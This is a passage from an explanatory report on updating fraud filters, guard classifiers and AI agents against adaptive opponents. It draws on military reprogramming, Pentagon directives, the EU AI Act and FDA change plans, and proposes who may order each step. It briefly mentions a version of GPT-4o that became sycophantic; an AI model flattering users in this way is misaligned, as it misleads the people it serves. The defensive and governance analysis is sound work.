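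In anticipatory training, the model's owner uses simulated attackers to look for evasions before release. This lengthens the adaptation time instead of shortening the update cycle, and it works to the extent that the simulated attackers find what real ones would. The attacks they find are useful additions to the regression test. The final test, however, needs an attacker that the model did not train against, because hardened models can still fail against a new one, as they did in *DARWIN*. Anticipatory training also does nothing about evasions that appear after release.

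The evidence supports a combination of update regimes, although no regulator prescribes this particular one. The owner would train the main model against simulated attackers before each release, fix new evasions when an alarm or audit reveals them, and review the whole system on a schedule. Only low-stakes systems with trustworthy labels would learn continuously while deployed.

### Two speeds

An owner can respond to an alarm within days only if the fix is small. Many filters and agents have parts separate from the main model, such as rules, thresholds and guard classifiers. Changing one of them affects a limited set of decisions, and the owner can quickly undo the change. The main model affects every decision, so it should change slowly, after a full evaluation.

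For example, fraudsters discover that a bank's model passes small payments to new payees. Within two days, an analyst adds a rule that asks customers to confirm such payments. Over the next three months, the bank collects labelled examples, retrains the main model and tests it with the rule switched off. If the new model catches the fraud by itself, the bank removes the rule so that honest customers no longer have to confirm these payments.

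The table applies the exposure formula to both speeds.

| Adaptation time | Exposure with 2-day fixes | Number of 2-day fixes a year | Exposure with 90-day retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 67% | 122 | 99% |
| 7 days | 22% | 41 | 93% |
| 28 days | 7% | 12 | 76% |

If opponents take 7 days to adapt, 2-day fixes leave an exposure of 2/9, or 22%, and 90-day retraining leaves 90/97, or 93%. This comparison assumes that a small fix works for as long as a new model would. It may not, because a rule against one trick often leaves close variants working. Even so, exposure with 2-day fixes stays below 93% as long as opponents need more than about four hours to get around each one. The larger problem with short-lived fixes is the number the team has to make and test.

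The two days also have to cover the whole update cycle, starting with the evasion's first use. If the bank takes a week to notice the fraud, exposure will be over 50% however quickly the analyst writes the rule.

A change should qualify for the fast route only if it affects a specific kind of decision, gives the model no new powers, and is easy to undo. It should also expire after a few months unless someone renews it. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A one-line change to a threshold can block every customer's payments, and the CrowdStrike outage began with a small configuration update.

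### How the US Air Force reprograms its equipment

The US Air Force makes a similar division in the equipment that warns its aircraft of enemy radars and jams them. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), which its units must follow, separates mission data from the operational flight program. Mission data list the signals the equipment may meet and how it should respond, while the flight program is the software that runs it. Changing only the mission data does not count as modifying the aircraft, so it needs less paperwork.

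A new threat leads to a new mission file in six steps:

1. Analysts and computer models compare recently recorded signals with known ones and flag any changes. Aircrews can also report that their equipment responded wrongly.
2. A reprogramming centre can ask intelligence analysts whether the change is real, but it starts work before they answer.
3. The centre works out how the change affects the equipment. With the commands involved, it decides whether to do nothing, change tactics, reprogram, or alter or replace hardware. It also recommends interim measures to the units, such as different tactics.
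4. Engineers prepare the new data and test them in a laboratory, and in flight if necessary.
5. The centre sends the file to the units, with a message that explains the effects of installing it and of not installing it.
6. The units' major command authorizes the installation, and the units report when they have finished.

The files also include American, commercial and other foreign signals, so that the equipment does not classify them as threats. A guard classifier needs harmless examples for the same reason.

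In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours. The goal for urgent changes is 72 hours, and routine changes usually wait for the next scheduled update. Both goals count from when a change passes validation, so they exclude the time spent noticing the threat and validating the change. If those steps took five days, an emergency fix would take six days in total. Against opponents who adapt in seven days, the exposure would be 46%, compared with 13% if only the 24 hours were counted.

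Even emergency changes go through laboratory testing. The manual postpones only the check that new data work with the equipment that loads and tests the files, and it doesn't postpone that check for changes to the flight program. Deciding beforehand which test can wait is safer than leaving the choice to a tired team during an attack. Units also rehearse the emergency process in exercises, as the 8th Fighter Wing's *8FWI10-101* (2013) describes. The manual was apparently still in force in December 2024, when Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024) implemented it.

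The 24-hour and 72-hour figures are goals, not measured results. In 2023, Colonel Joshua Koslov told reporters that F-15 and B-52 aircraft had received updates quarterly, presumably meaning routine updates. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Koslov's "moonshot" was three hours. The three hours would cover sending data from the front, analysing them and producing the new files, but not the time before a unit first records the new signal.

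A mission file is also easier to check than a classifier. Engineers can see which entries they changed, whereas retraining a classifier can alter its decisions on cases unrelated to the new examples. A retrained guard classifier therefore needs broader tests than a new mission file or a single new rule.

### When small fixes add up

One objection to the fast route is that, after many small fixes, the system in use is no longer the one its owner evaluated. With 41 fixes a year, there are 820 pairs of fixes that could interact badly, and testing each fix alone covers none of them. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked good separately. Small errors can also add up. If a team accepts any fix that raises the false positive rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points, 41 fixes could all pass and together raise it by 4.1 points.

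The team can prevent this gradual increase by comparing each version with both the previous one and the last one that passed a full review. It should run the regression test on the complete system, with every rule and guard switched on. The test should cover accuracy and also limits on behaviour, such as whether an agent still asks before it spends money.

Staged release can reveal large faults that the tests missed. Consider an email service that carries 10 million messages a day between people who have written to each other for years. Nearly all are harmless, and the filter normally flags 0.1% of them. The company first applies a fix to 1% of this traffic, or about 4,200 messages an hour. If a fault makes the filter flag 1% of those messages, the company will see about 42 flags in the first hour instead of 4. But if the rate rises only to 0.12%, the company will see about 120 flags a day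 instead of 100, which could be chance. To find such a small fault, it would need several days or a larger share of the traffic.

Rollback, or restoring the previous version, limits the damage from any fault the team finds in an update. It also brings back the weakness that the update fixed, which opponents know about by then. If poisoned data caused the fault, the team must also remove that data, or the next version will learn from it again. Opponents may also try to provoke a rollback. After a fix that works, spammers could send thousands of false complaints about blocked mail. The decision to roll back should therefore depend partly on evidence that opponents can't easily control, such as planted test cases.

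Every three months or so, the team should review the whole system and remove fixes that the latest main model makes unnecessary. If the new model replaced all the existing fixes, no more than about ten, which form 45 pairs, would be active at once. The team should keep the test cases for the fixes it removes, because opponents sometimes return to old tactics.

These precautions address most of the objection, though a full review can still miss faults that nobody thought to test for. They also add little time. If automated tests take four hours and staged release takes eight, a 2-day fix becomes a 2.5-day fix, and exposure rises from 22% to 26%.

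### When no update is fast enough

Some evasions, such as the switch from text spam to image spam, can't be fixed with a small change to the model. If the only fix is retraining that takes 90 days, and opponents adapt to each new model in 7 days, they have a working evasion 93% of the time. The owner should then assume that the model is already failing and limit the consequences.

The simplest way is to restrict what the model may do alone. A shopping agent might be allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase without asking, with a limit of $200 a day so that an attacker can't split a large purchase into small ones. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, applies a similar idea to weapons that need senior approval. If such a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

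People can make the riskiest decisions themselves, but only a limited number of them. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. An opponent who sends 1,000 doubtful cases would keep more than four reviewers busy for a day and delay the review of some real attacks. Human decisions also come too late for some uses, such as stopping a jet-powered drone.

The owner can also make evasion harder, but with a 90-day retraining, the adaptation time would have to rise from 7 days to 90 to cut exposure to 50%. Making evasion unprofitable may be easier. Needing a new phone number and bank account for every attempt makes it more expensive for a fraudster to test a new trick, and a low payment limit reduces what the trick can earn.

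Defences held in reserve can protect a system during a long retraining. Suppose a bank has a secret second fraud detector that it can switch on one day after a new evasion appears, and fraudsters need 30 days to get around it. Over the 97 days between main releases, exposure falls from 93% to 62%. With three such detectors, used one after another, exposure would fall to about 3%. But fraudsters would then know about all three, and the bank would need new ones for the next cycle.

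Armed forces do the same with "wartime reserve modes", ways of operating equipment that they keep secret until a war. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cites joint policies on them from 1987 and 1990. Keeping a defense in reserve leaves people without its protection, as happened to the British bomber crews who flew without Window for more than a year. A reserve model also goes out of date in storage, so its owner has to keep testing it on recent data without letting opponents observe its decisions.

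If these measures are not enough, the model should stop making decisions. Its owner should set the error rate at which this happens in advance, by comparing the model with whatever would replace it. If the replacement is an overloaded team of investigators who would miss 15% of fraud, a model that misses 12% should probably stay in service.

The owner also has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. If the limit is 15% and the model misses 20 of 100 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be below the limit, but if it misses 80 of 400, the true rate is almost certainly above it. Where a mistake could kill someone, the owner should act on the smaller sample.

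A saboteur might raise the model's error rate to get it withdrawn. The owner should therefore replace a withdrawn model with a fallback that has already been tested, such as an older model with tighter limits or a queue for human decisions. For weapons, the Department of Defense similarly defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not as avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets".

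### Rules on changed models

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, but it deals with opponents more directly than most civilian rules. It requires systems to function against "adaptive adversaries". For weapons that need senior approval, tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Any change after a weapon's initial operational tests must be tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's environment that call for new tests, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

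A Department of Defense directive requires some autonomous weapons to get approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the directive's separate testing requirements. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover a malware classifier.

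These rules may have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the updated directive.

The Pentagon's AI strategy puts much more weight on speed. A January memorandum from the Department of War (2026) calls for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where policies slow the department down, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board might be able to waive the directive's requirements.

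One of the strategy's aims is "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Replacing the main model monthly would not achieve this against opponents who adapt in a week. Exposure would be 30/37, or 81%, even if every new model closed all known evasions. A newer model may be more robust in general, but its developer may not have trained it against the evasion that currently works. Monthly replacement also reverses the two-speed approach, because the part with the widest effects changes fastest. Standing automated tests would make monthly replacement less risky. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon expand such testing.

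The European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Many of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment are not substantial modifications.

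The Act also requires providers to monitor these systems after release, and to correct, disable or withdraw any that no longer comply. This monitoring matters most for models with opponents, because opponents can learn to evade a model that nobody has altered, and without a substantial modification there is no new assessment. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, treats new countermeasures as a possible reason for a new review. Many filters, including models that detect financial fraud, fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, so the date depends on whether that proposal became law.

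The FDA's rules for medical devices come closest to approving fast updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for later changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, so the document only recommends what a plan should contain.

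*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the FDA does not appear to have authorized any device with generative AI, so there is little experience with the kind of model behind a chatbot. Medical devices also face few adversaries, and a new scanner is easier to plan for than an unknown attack. But an owner can specify the update method without knowing the attack. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its guard classifier on any new kind of jailbreak, provided that the false positive rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points and the complete system passes its regression test.

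### Who may order each step

The Air Force divides decisions about an update among several people. An officer in a flying unit can request a change, the major command validates it, and a reprogramming centre builds and tests it. The command's approval to install it is "authorization, not direction", and a commander makes the final decision about which software to load.

Control is harder to arrange when a supplier trains the model. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for how forces use AI. A strict reading of the approval requirement could delay an urgent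 fix to a guard classifier while the supplier waits. A plan like the FDA's would avoid most of this delay, because the government could approve a class of small fixes once and have the supplier report each one.

The following table adapts these arrangements to a company that runs its own model. It is a proposal, not a summary of existing rules.

| Step | Who may order it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
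| Add a rule or move a threshold within set limits | An analyst on duty, after a colleague's check | The complete system passes the regression test |
| Release a retrained guard classifier | The head of the response team | Staged release, with the old version ready to restore |
| Restrict the model or restore its last version | Anyone on duty | A written explanation within a day |
| Postpone a test | An executive outside the response team | The test is on a list of those that can wait, and has a new deadline |
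| Switch on a reserve defence | The executive responsible for the system | Work on a longer-lasting fix has begun |
| Release a new main model | A reviewer who did not help build it | Full evaluation |
| Withdraw the model | Anyone on duty, or an automatic switch if nobody responds | The model has reached the stated error rate |
| Return the model to service | The reviewer who approves new main models | The team has found and fixed the cause |

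Under this arrangement, one person can restrict the model quickly, but lifting the restriction takes an independent decision. Mistaken restrictions will sometimes block honest customers for a few hours. The company could see from the written explanations how often this happens, and allow fewer people to restrict the model if staff were doing it too freely.
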